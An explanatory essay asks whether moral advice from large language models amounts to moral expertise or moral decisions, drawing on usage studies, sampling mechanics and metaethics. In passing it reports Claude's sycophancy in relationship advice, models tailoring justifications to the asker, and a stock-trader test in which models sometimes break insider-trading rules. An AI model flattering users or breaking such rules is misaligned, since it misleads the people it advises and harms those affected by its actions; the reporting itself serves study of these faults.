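# Do moral judgements produced by large language models count as moral expertise or as moral decisions?

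## What happens when a language model answers a moral question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind. People use chatbots mainly to look things up and get work done, but also ask them moral questions, and the replies often read like the advice of a thoughtful person. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a program that gives good moral advice is therefore a moral expert. They also disagree about whether it makes moral decisions like a person who weighs options and can reject what they were taught.

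Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* opens with a typical question: should I tell my friend that their boyfriend is cheating on them? Suppose a user types this into a chatbot, and the model recommends telling the friend. Its stated reasons are that the friend is making plans based on a false belief, would probably want to know, and would feel doubly betrayed on finding out later that the user had kept quiet. It adds that the user should describe only what they saw, in private, and let the friend decide what to do about the relationship.

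Estimates of how often people ask such questions vary with what researchers count. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 6% did. Most of these conversations concerned health, careers or money. Relationships, the category that would include the cheating partner, made up 12% of these, or roughly 0.7% of all the conversations. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations dealt with relationships, feelings and personal reflection, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

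*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gives a lower figure, from 10,000 opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only 92, or 0.9%, asked for personal advice. In 23 of the 92, two of the user's central values conflicted, as honesty and keeping the peace might for someone who knows about an affair. The count leaves out dilemmas that emerge later in a conversation, and Anthropic (2026) found that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use.

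These are small shares of a very large total. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use conversational AI each month at more than a billion. Surveys, which count people rather than conversations, give higher figures. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults, released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, in which 21% used chatbots for personal guidance. Among Generation Z adults, the figure was 42%. Self-reports may be too low. The 52 people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues had underestimated how often they asked a model for judgements and decisions on personal matters.

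### How the model produces the answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its first and longest phase of training, it predicts the next token in passages that people wrote. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the model receives the real preceding text at each position, not its own earlier guesses, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that came next a higher probability. This procedure rewards matching the text, whether or not the advice in it is sound. Still, to predict an advice column about infidelity well, a model has to capture which considerations columnists raise and which side they tend to take.

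A model fresh from this phase continues whatever text it receives. Given the question about the cheating partner, it might add a second question, or an insult of the kind common on internet forums. Post-training, the training that comes after next-word prediction, shapes the model's manner, its values and what it refuses to do. Anthropic guides much of this work with *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. The company describes the document's role in training as crucial.

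Relationship advice is one example of how developers use post-training. In its study of guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 25% of relationship conversations, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The company then wrote artificial relationship scenarios that imitated the ways users push back, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade how well the replies followed the constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of its predecessor on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two versions, so it cannot say how much of the drop came from the new training data. Either way, the advice a user gets about a cheating partner partly reflects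 what the developer's staff think good advice looks like.

Once training is over, the model produces a reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator controls. Suppose the reply so far reads "I think you should" and, for simplicity, that only three continuations are possible: "tell" with a score of 2, "talk" with a score of 1 and "wait" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "tell" rises to about 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 51% at a temperature of 2.

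The software then picks a token from this distribution, a step called sampling. Keshet lists the usual methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the extended text. An early choice can therefore influence everything after it. If the software picks "talk", a sentence about speaking to the partner first becomes likely, probably followed by reasons for doing so.

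Before giving a final answer, reasoning models write a reasoning trace, an intermediate text that may list considerations, try out an answer and reconsider it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) prints a trace about a case similar to that of the cheating partner. A woman asks a neighbour whether her husband is seeing someone, and the neighbour, who knows that he is, says they don't think so. The trace includes the points that the neighbour may have had no duty to tell her and could have said "I don't know", as well as the question of whether the lie prevented conflict. It ends with the verdict that the neighbour was wrong to lie. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and the final answer then depends partly on it. The trace reads like deliberation, but whether it is deliberation is a harder question, on which Keshet and others take firm positions.

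### Asking twice

Because sampling involves chance, a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with everyday moral conflicts. They collected 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged every post three times, with identical instructions and a fairly low temperature of 0.4, choosing each time among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%.

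For 200 of the posts, they drew fifteen answers from each model and computed the normalised entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 when all the verdicts agree and 1 when they divide evenly among the five options. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. Fourteen matching verdicts and one different one would give about 0.15. On some posts a model gave the same verdict every time, while on others, mostly those open to more than one plausible judgement, its verdicts varied.

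Both of those models are now old. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral reasoning about healthcare, covers 19 model configurations, each of which was asked every question ten times. Depending on the question, the typical configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of trials. That looks much less consistent than GPT-4.1's answers, but these answers were ratings on five-point and seven-point scales, so a change may only be a step from one degree of responsibility to the next. Random answers would have agreed far less often.

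A user who asks twice about the cheating partner will therefore usually get the same recommendation, but occasionally a different one. Random sampling alone can produce the difference, even when the wording and the facts stay the same. People also change their minds about such cases, so the variation does not by itself show that the model decided nothing, although Keshet argues on other grounds that sampling is not choosing.

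### What one can ask about the answer

The first run might recommend telling the friend, and the second might recommend speaking to the partner first. A reader can ask whether either reply is right, or at least well argued. This is a question about moral content, meaning a moral verdict, argument or piece of advice considered apart from whoever or whatever produced it. The reader answers it by examining the reasons, for example whether the friend has a claim to know and whether the user's evidence is good enough to act on. The same words in an anonymous letter would deserve the same assessment.

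Whether the source of the reply has expertise is a separate question. A moral expert is someone unusually good at moral judgement, conduct or analysis. One good reply does not establish expertise, since even a poor judge can be right by luck. Good judges can also get hard cases wrong. Expertise matters to a user who cannot tell whether the reasons are good and has to rely on the reliability of the source. *Scientific American* cites research in which people rated model advice as more trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column, but it also warns that people do not always recognise good advice.

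Another question is whether anyone or anything made a decision. An agent makes a moral decision when it weighs options and settles on what to do or hold right, in a way it can be asked to answer for. In the cheating-partner case, the user is at least one candidate, since they will either tell the friend or keep quiet and may have to explain that choice later. It is far less clear whether the model made a decision of its own when it produced "tell", but everyday grammar makes it easy to assume that it did. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a verb such as "says" invites readers to treat its subject as an intentional speaker. "Recommends" has the same effect. It describes the text accurately enough, but it is not evidence about what produced the text.

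Users often ask language models for moral judgements or decisions. Cheng and colleagues distinguish requests for a normative judgement ("is it wrong to keep quiet?") from requests for a decision ("should I tell her?") and from requests for material that users will weigh for themselves, such as other points of view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI "am I doing the right thing", received firm instructions about dating, spending or careers, and often adopted the system's standards as their own. But treating a model's reply as a decision does not make the model a decision-maker, just as following a coin toss does not make the coin one.

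A being that can make moral decisions in the full sense is a moral agent. It can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. The AI industry uses "agent" much more loosely, for a program that pursues a goal through a series of steps, such as searching files or sending messages, with little supervision. Freire and colleagues call such a program an "agentic tool", to acknowledge that it operates with some independence without implying that it has intentions or bears responsibility. A model can be an agent in the industry's sense, but philosophers dispute whether any model is a moral agent.

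The difference matters more as models move from giving advice to carrying out tasks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that they now screen content, grade the output of other models and act as agents whose choices affect people who never see a prompt. Stanford University researchers analysed Claude conversations from April and May 2026. According to Anthropic, they found that over half involved handing over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, although people still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations. If the user in the cheating-partner case had given an AI agent access to their messages, the agent itself might write to the friend, and the friend and the partner would live with the result though neither had consulted it.

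In that setting, variation between runs changes what happens to people. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reran a well-known test in which a model plays a stock trader and can break insider trading rules. With all settings fixed, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches of 300 runs. Changing only the temperature moved one model's rate by up to 48 percentage points.

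## Why a good moral answer and a moral decision are separate questions

Suppose the chatbot's advice about the cheating partner is good. Whether the model decided anything in producing that advice is still open. An argument with three premises explains why:

1. Whether a moral claim is correct or well supported depends on its content and on the facts of the case.
2. Deciding is something an agent does, by weighing options and settling on one of them.
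3. Each can occur without the other. A source that decides nothing can supply correct or well-supported moral content, and an agent can decide and still get the matter wrong.

Without a further premise, therefore, nobody can infer from a good moral answer that a model made a decision, or from a decision that the answer is good. Someone might propose that only a being that weighs options could give advice this good, but they would have to defend that premise. This argument leaves open whether models make decisions.

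Moral content is valid, in the sense of the first premise, if it is correct or well supported by reasons. Logicians use the word more narrowly, for arguments whose conclusion follows from their premises. Advice can be well supported by the available information and still be wrong. Telling the friend about the other woman may have looked sensible given what the user typed, but the advice is misplaced if the couple has an open relationship and the friend already knows.

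The first premise has to hold up under different theories of what morality is. Realists believe in moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) compares an AI adviser built on realist assumptions to a moral microscope, which would reveal moral facts that people cannot see unaided. A microscope can show something accurately without deciding anything. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, and on their view the adviser is more like an automated food critic, whose expert opinions are ultimately a matter of taste. These opinions can be correct only in a weaker sense, but a reader can still check whether one fits the facts of the case and the critic's other opinions. Error theorists go further and hold that all moral claims are false, because such claims presuppose objective values that do not exist. They would reject a chatbot's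 moral advice for the same reason as a human columnist's, whether or not anyone had made a decision.

One form of subjectivism does challenge the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes it as the view that a speaker who calls an action right is saying that they approve of it. The same sentence could then be true when one person says it and false when another does. "It is right to tell her" would be false if said by a chatbot that approves of nothing. Anyone who holds this theory has to add facts about the speaker to the premise. But the theory also has the awkward implication that two friends who gave the user opposite recommendations would not disagree, since each would only be reporting their own approval.

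### Four sources of an answer

To test the third premise, consider some different sources the user might consult about the cheating partner.

| | Sound content | Unsound content |
|---|---|---|
| The source decides | A thoughtful person weighs the friend's claim to know against the risk of error and settles on telling her in private | A sincere person thinks hard about it and settles on exposing the partner at a party |
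| The source decides nothing | A book of case ethics, or an anonymous letter, contains good advice that fits the case | A coin toss picks an option without any reason for it |

The sincere person makes a full moral decision, but it is a bad one. The coin is in the right-hand column because no reason supports its result, although it will sometimes land on the correct option by luck.

The reasons in the book and the letter can be good whether or not their writers made a moral decision. A critic could object that both writers presumably made up their minds before they wrote. But the book's author never considered this user's case, and the letter-writer may have copied the advice from a novel, or argued for the opposite of what they believed as an exercise. The objection does suggest a weaker claim, that sound moral content always goes back to somebody who once weighed something. That is plausible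 for language models, which learn from human writing. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes the ethics of current systems as an extension of the ethics of their designers, and sometimes of their users. If so, people made the decisions, which is no reason to think the model made any.

A good reply from a chatbot therefore belongs in the left-hand column, but even a careful reader cannot tell from the reply which row it belongs in.

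### Two meanings of "judgement"

The word "judgement" can mean either the act of judging or the conclusion reached, which makes the two easy to confuse. A court's judgement may take three weeks, in the first sense, and run to forty pages, in the second. "The model makes good moral judgements" can likewise be a claim about the activity of judging or about the sentences the model produces.

Philosophers of ethics have had to separate claims about moral language from claims about moral psychology. Non-cognitivists usually hold both that moral sentences are not true or false in any substantial sense and that the states of mind they express are not beliefs, but some philosophers accept only one of these theses.

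People who are impressed by models tend to assume that whatever produces moral judgements is judging, so they conclude from a model's good answers that it is a moral judge. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, finds this assumption in much research that puts hypothetical dilemmas to a model as though it were a human subject. In one of Dai's examples, Tanmay and colleagues adapted the Defining Issues Test, a psychological measure of a person's moral development, and suggested that GPT-4 scored in the range of a graduate student. The score only summarises a set of answers. Moral development happens to a person over years, and the test was designed for people, whose answers can be expected to reflect it.

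Sceptics can err in the other direction by inferring that, because a model does not judge, nothing in its output can be right or wrong. Lu comes close to this, calling the "moral statements" of current models mere token predictions, made for purposes such as satisfying users. That may be how the statements are produced, but it does not count against what they state. Lu also thinks that models' present answers to questions about human ethics have little theoretical interest, because the models lack moral capacities. The answers may tell us little about an AI's own outlook, but any good arguments they contain are still worth reading.

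Keshet, who denies that language models are agents at all, distinguishes a thin sort of normativity from moral responsibility. The thin sort covers anything whose output people can assess as correct or incorrect, while moral responsibility requires someone who can justify or repudiate what they did. A model's moral advice can be correct or incorrect without the model being morally responsible for it.

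The best-known comparison of a model with an ethicist shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023), in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, gave GPT-4 twenty dilemmas from Appiah's column, and raters found its answers about as useful as Appiah's. The paper proposes judging the technology for this purpose by what it produces, not by how it works. It points out that epidemiological models helped governments during the Covid-19 pandemic without any understanding of death or suffering. But the paper also treats the ratings as a measure of "the capabilities of the agent" that gives the advice.

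Terwiesch was more careful in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where the two researchers worked. The host, Dan Loney, asked whether it was too much of a leap to assume that AI could make "those types of decisions". Terwiesch answered that the team had not tested whether AI has feelings, consciousness or "moral capabilities", and added that in his opinion it has none of them. The team had tested whether GPT-4 could produce ethical advice that people find useful. Terwiesch wanted users to treat the advice as a stimulus for their own deliberation and to make the decision themselves.

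The disclaimer is right, and it limits what either side can conclude from the study. Ratings of usefulness do not show that GPT-4 makes moral decisions, nor do they support Terwiesch's opinion that it lacks moral capabilities. Freire and colleagues say that such judgements concern people's evaluations of the output, not moral understanding in the model. The ratings also do not establish that the advice is valid, since bad advice can seem useful. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, people accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons. The same was true of advice they believed came from a human moral adviser. This suggests that people's acceptance of advice is a poor guide to whether the reasons for it are good.

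The confusion persists in a later Knowledge at Wharton article on the team's follow-up work. The article says people are sceptical about AI's ability to make moral "decisions", but the experiments measured how people received AI's advice.

### Must whoever judges be moved?

Some philosophers hold that a person cannot sincerely judge an action to be right without being at least a little motivated to do it, though fear or depression may defeat that motivation. This view, called motivational internalism, fits how we judge other people's sincerity. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues observe in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* that we tend to doubt the sincerity of someone who calls eating meat wrong but shows no inclination to avoid it. Michael Smith argues that internalism also explains why people's motivation changes when their moral judgements change. If someone who has been protesting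 outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible, we expect them to stop protesting.

In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) apply this to machines. Psychopaths can tell right from wrong but do not care, so internalists often say that they make moral judgements only in an "inverted commas" sense, using the words as others do without judging. An AI that sorts right from wrong with no motivation to act on the distinction would be in the same position. To an internalist, an engineer who wants a machine to make moral judgements must also give it motivation, and Frank and Klincewicz find it mysterious what motivation could be for an AI.

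If internalism is true and no language model is motivated by anything, then models make no moral judgements, in the sense of acts of judging. Their output could still have moral content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the court that what they did was wrong. Internalists deny that this criminal is making a genuine moral judgement. But what the criminal says is true, and their insincerity gives the court no reason to think the crime less wrong.

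A related view, existence internalism, concerns rightness and goodness themselves and holds that nothing can be good unless grasping it could motivate someone. That still puts no condition on the adviser. If telling the friend is the right thing to do, the user who reads the advice must be capable of being motivated to do it.

Philosophers dispute internalism even as a claim about the act of judging. Externalists hold that moral judgements usually motivate people only because people also have certain desires, such as the desire to be a good person. They cite cases such as an aid worker who, after twenty years, feels they have done enough and loses all motivation to go on, but still judges that they ought to. The philosopher Adina Roskies also cites patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients reason about moral questions at a normal level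 but often fail to act on their answers, and they lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged material. Critics reply that the patients may lack moral concepts, or may be motivated after all.

Internalists have also loosened their view to accommodate such cases. In a communal version that Jon Tresan has considered, a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A model's output would come closer to meeting this kind of condition, because the people whose writing it learned from tend to act on such claims. But the condition applies to beliefs, and whether a model has any is also disputed.

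On any of these positions, a moral judgement is still not a decision. A user can judge that they ought to tell the friend, be motivated by that judgement, and still decide to keep quiet because they dread the conversation. Björklund and colleagues say only that concluding that one morally ought to do something "typically" leads to a decision. Lu makes a similar distinction between motivation and intention. Someone can feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help, or intend to keep a promise with little desire to keep it. A model that was somehow motivated by its own advice might therefore satisfy an internalist without having decided anything.

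### Moral words without attitudes

Expressivists raise an objection based on what moral sentences mean. They hold that these sentences primarily express attitudes for or against something, rather than describe it. Emotivists, the earliest expressivists, compared calling a person virtuous to cheering for them. If expressivists are right, a source without such attitudes seems to say nothing moral when it produces a moral sentence.

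On the expressivist's own account, the meaning of a moral sentence does not depend on what its source feels. Van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015) describes moral sentences as conventional devices for expressing attitudes. A printed sympathy card expresses sympathy even though the printing press feels none, because English speakers use those words for that purpose. According to the emotivist account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker must have the attitude for the speech act to be sincere. A model without attitudes may therefore be incapable of sincerity, but its sentences still have their usual meaning.

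It is less obvious how anyone could assess such content as right or wrong. Some early non-cognitivists thought nobody could. Rudolf Carnap read "killing is evil" as meaning "do not kill", and concluded that there is no moral knowledge or error. That would defeat the first premise of the separation argument, but for human ethicists as much as for machines. Most contemporary expressivists want to show that everyday moral argument is legitimate, and some explain truth itself in expressivist terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes one such account, in which calling a claim true expresses agreement with it or confidence in it. On that account, a user who calls the chatbot's advice right expresses their own agreement, and the chatbot does not have to agree with anything.

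Allan Gibbard's version specifies the content of a normative judgement in more detail, without mentioning its source. The content is represented by the combinations of facts and norms that the judgement rules out. Each combination is a pair, $(w, n)$, where $w$ is a way the world might be and $n$ is a system of norms that forbids, permits or requires various kinds of action. "Keeping quiet is permissible" rules out every pair in which $w$ makes keeping quiet a form of deception and $n$ forbids deception. Suppose a reply states that deception is always forbidden, that keeping quiet would be deception, and that keeping quiet is permissible. No pair is compatible with all three claims, so the reply is inconsistent, and a reader can see this without knowing who or what wrote it. R. M. Hare, who treats moral claims as a kind of prescription, adds a further test: anyone who calls an action wrong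 must also call relevantly similar actions wrong, whoever does them.

These tests measure consistency, and consistent advice can still be bad. To judge whether the advice is good, an expressivist reader has to rely on norms they accept themselves, as they would with advice in a letter from a bishop.

Lu thinks standard expressivism fits AI badly for another reason. Even a very capable system might lack emotions and desires, so expressivists would struggle to explain what its moral judgements express. But Lu finds the same problem in standard cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express beliefs, since the system might also lack beliefs in the human sense. That parallel weakens the objection from expressivism. If a model's moral sentences had no moral meaning because it lacked the right attitudes, its other sentences should have no factual meaning if it lacked beliefs. Yet a chatbot's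 statement that water boils at 100°C at standard pressure is true whether or not the chatbot believes anything.

### When good output piles up

The anonymous letter gives one piece of advice, whereas a model can give good advice on thousands of cases, including ones nobody has described before, and reply sensibly to objections. Functionalists might say that at some point there is no difference between doing this and deciding. They hold that something is a belief or a decision because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it affects, and not because of what it is made of.

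This is a serious challenge, but functionalism properly stated does not equate deciding with good output. Causal roles include what happens inside a system, and different internal processes can produce the same answers. Lu illustrates this with board games. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed the victory to fast search and hand-written evaluation rules, and few thought the machine had insight into chess. When AlphaGo beat the best Go players some twenty years later, professionals began to study its moves, and many came to think it understood the game. Observers described the two machines differently because they won in different ways.

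The quality of a moral answer also doesn't show whether it was a decision. The sincere person who plans to expose the partner at a party has gone through the whole process of deciding, but has decided badly. By a functionalist's standards, a model that gave bad advice could be deciding too, if the right sort of process produced the advice. Functionalists need evidence of a pattern, such as a system revising its verdict when the reasons change and then acting on the revised verdict, and good advice alone doesn't provide that evidence.

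Lu favours functional criteria for saying that an AI has its own ethics, but accepts that a perfect mimic could in principle produce all the outward signs. Lu replies that we may still attribute the inner capacities when they are the simplest explanation of sustained and novel moral behaviour. That may be a good principle, but it is the kind of further premise that, according to the separation argument, the inference from behaviour to inner capacities needs. Lu also does not think that current language models meet its conditions. Keshet would reject the inference even for a model that did, on the ground that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself.

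### What a good answer is evidence for

Someone who will want advice again has a practical objection to separating whether a moral answer is good from whether it is a moral decision. They can examine the reasons in today's reply, but to rely on a later one, perhaps about a medical choice for a dying parent, they need to know something about the process that will produce it.

This complaint is justified, because some processes would give good answers to easy questions and bad answers to others. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that GPT-4's high ratings might result from training that makes models agreeable. An agreeable adviser does well only when the user is already right. Appiah, in correspondence that Terwiesch later described, attributed the result partly to the model finding a "cultural average", which would serve users well only where the culture's average view is sound. *Tracing Moral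 Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more warning signs from studies of earlier models. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues found that the principles models endorsed did not always match their verdicts on particular cases. In 2022, Simmons found that models fitted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.

Users cannot easily check for such faults. Frank and Klincewicz point out that people can verify a machine's moral answer only by comparing it with their other values, principles and verdicts. A chemist who doubts an instrument can run an independent experiment, but ethics has no test that is as widely accepted. This comparison is least reliable in hard cases, where users are least sure of their own view and most need advice.

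A process can be reliable without deciding anything. Keshet uses a thermometer as an example of a device that has no thoughts of its own. People trust thermometers because they know how they work and have compared their readings with others. Conversely, many people who deliberate sincerely are less reliable about morals than a good book. So learning how a model produces its answers can help a user judge how far to trust it, without first settling whether it makes decisions.

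Evidence can also run from the answers to the process, and Bayes' rule shows how far. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that a system weighs options and settles on one, and $G$ the observation that it gave a good answer. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(\text{not } D \mid G)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(G \mid \text{not } D)}$$

The last fraction is the probability of a good answer if the system decides, divided by the probability if it does not. Someone might start out 10% confident that a model decides. Advice about infidelity is common in the text that models learn from, so a model might give a good answer to the cheating-partner question 90% of the time without deciding anything, and 95% of the time if it did decide. The good answer then raises the person's confidence only to about 10.5%. A result that was 50% likely if the model decided and 5% likely if it did not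 would raise it to about 53%. These figures are invented, and Keshet, who argues from how models are built, would start far below 10%. But they show why even many good answers to familiar questions provide little evidence about whether a model decides. Unfamiliar cases are more informative, especially pairs in which one morally relevant fact changes but the wording hardly does, because a system that only reproduces common advice is likely to give the same answer to both.

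## What it takes to be a moral expert

A user who expects to want advice again has reason to look for an expert they can rely on even when they cannot check the answer. In *Artificial moral experts*, Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023) start from a general definition of expertise by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson and colleagues. An expert in a field has unusually extensive knowledge of it, and unusual skill in applying that knowledge to new problems, compared with other members of some population.

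Someone who has memorised a medical textbook but cannot diagnose a patient has the knowledge without the skill. Expertise also depends on the comparison group. A village pharmacist is an expert on drugs compared with the customers, but probably not compared with a professor of pharmacology. To judge whether a chatbot is a moral expert, we must first specify a comparison group, such as the user, the friends the user would otherwise ask, or professional ethicists.

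### Singer's case for moral philosophers

In the mid-twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their work gave them authority on how people should live. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. A. J. Ayer, an emotivist, wrote in 1949 that it is a mistake to look to moral philosophers for guidance, because moral philosophy only analyses what people are doing when they make moral judgements.

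Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, replied to both but took a third opponent, Gilbert Ryle, more seriously. Ryle had argued that knowing right from wrong is largely a matter of caring about it. On his view, a person can stop caring about the difference but cannot forget it, so an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer agreed that caring is essential but pointed out that values conflict. In his example, a rich man has paid someone too much, and that person could either point out the error or donate the extra to people who are starving. Someone who cares about both honesty and charity still has to work out what to do. The user who knows about the cheating boyfriend faces a similar conflict if they care both about being honest with their friend and about not wrecking a relationship on weak evidence.

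In Singer's example, a person wondering whether to eat meat has to gather information, for instance about how animals suffer and how farmers rear them, and select what is relevant. They then have to combine it with a basic moral position and watch for bias, such as their own liking for meat. On his account, moral philosophers should reach a "soundly based conclusion" more often than people who have neither their knowledge of moral concepts and arguments nor their ample time. This claim is fairly modest, since it allows philosophers to be wrong often, as long as others are wrong more often.

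Looking back on the article, Singer (2015) argued in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that philosophers can have practical influence even if, as Broad held, their job is only to clarify moral beliefs and check whether they form a coherent system. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet most do not condemn people who fail to give a comparable sum to save a child abroad. A philosopher can show that these beliefs seem to conflict. But as Singer admits, someone could restore consistency by saying that it is fine to let the child drown, so the philosopher can show what each position implies but cannot force anyone to accept those implications.

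Critics doubt that only philosophers have this skill. Kai Nielsen argued that philosophers have no technique for moral problems that a lawyer, novelist or historian lacks. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) drops time to think from Singer's list, because if two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one is not the greater expert. A good cook, for example, is usually faster than a beginner. On this view, a chatbot's speed does not count against it.

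Mintz-Woo distinguishes strong moral experts from weak ones. Strong experts know the correct moral position and reliably draw the right conclusions from it. Weak experts know several positions philosophers take seriously and can work out what follows from each, but do not know which is correct. A weak expert could tell the user that a consequentialist would compare the likely results of speaking and keeping quiet, while a Kantian would ask whether silence treats the friend with respect. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. *Why moral expertise needs moral theory* sets a higher standard than weak expertise, since it holds that expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best theory.

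Philosophers themselves tend to be more confident. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost a hundred countries, most of whom believed in moral expertise. Almost 40% credited philosophers with superior analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50% credited them with both those skills and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases. Respondents were rating their own profession, so the figures show little more than what philosophers believe about themselves. There is still an argument for crediting them with both, since according to *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, anyone who understands moral problems better must also, other things being equal, be a better judge of them.

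### Theory, perception and conduct

Singer's expert reasons from concepts and theories to a conclusion. In *Moral Expertise*, Jones and Schroeter (2012) contrast this intellectualist model with one from virtue ethics, in which the expert's central ability is to perceive what matters in a particular situation. People acquire this ability through experience and habit. A perceptive adviser might notice that the friend is about to sign a lease with her boyfriend, or that the user has disliked him for years and is a little too keen to break the news.

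Jones and Schroeter regard the extreme forms of the two models as caricatures. A theorist needs practical wisdom to apply principles to cases, and a perceptive person needs some theory to criticise principles. Jones and Schroeter prefer to think of moral expertise as having several strands and as limited to particular domains, because a value such as justice works differently in a family and in politics. For example, a hospice nurse may give excellent moral guidance about the last weeks of life but poor guidance about tax policy.

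Julia Driver divides the field by what the expert is good at. Driver (2014), in *Moral Expertise*, distinguishes three kinds of expert:

- The expert judger reaches true moral judgements more often than other people.
- The expert practitioner acts morally well more often than other people.
- The expert analyst has more insight than usual into the nature of morality.

A person can be one of these without being either of the others. Driver compares moral expertise with expertise in a language, where a novelist may write perfect sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar, and a grammarian may write badly. Similarly, someone who has never read philosophy may treat everyone around them well, while a professor who has written books on promising may fail to keep promises.

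Much of the argument about whether moral experts exist comes from confusing these kinds. Ryle's honest man is a practitioner, whereas Singer's philosopher is an analyst and perhaps a judger. Bina and colleagues therefore reject attempts to reduce moral expertise to a single type. They count as moral experts both people whose moral views deserve more weight than most people's and people who live better than most, and they see no reason why the two groups should coincide.

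### Moral understanding

Bruce Weinstein described a kind of expert who answers moral questions correctly but can't justify or explain the answers. Many philosophers think such a person falls short of full expertise because they lack understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) gives the most detailed account of this understanding. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person has to judge that it is true, judge that certain reasons make it true, and have six abilities. The table applies these abilities to the claim that the user should tell the friend, assuming the claim is true because the friend is making plans based on a false belief. The similar case in the table is a colleague who is about to invest more money with a business partner who is stealing from him.

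| Ability | In the example |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the point when told that she is planning her life around something untrue |
| Explain it in one's own words | Put that point to a third person without reciting it |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Start from her false belief and conclude that she should probably hear the truth |
| Draw the conclusion in a similar case | Start from the colleague's false belief and conclude that he should hear the truth too |
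| Give the reason for the conclusion | Explain why the user should tell the friend |
| Give the reason in a similar case | Explain why someone should warn the colleague |

Someone can know a moral truth without having these abilities. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women he knows call a man sexist, Peter may do well to believe them. He then knows something true about that man, but he still struggles to apply the word to new and less obvious cases.

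Peter's trouble explains why so many philosophers link expertise to understanding. The general definition of expertise requires skill with new problems, which a person can lack even with a stock of correct verdicts. Understanding also lets an adviser give reasons that the person asking can examine. However, Hills holds that a person can understand why a moral claim is true only if it is true. An eloquent explanation therefore does not prove that an adviser understands, since the verdict it supports may be mistaken.

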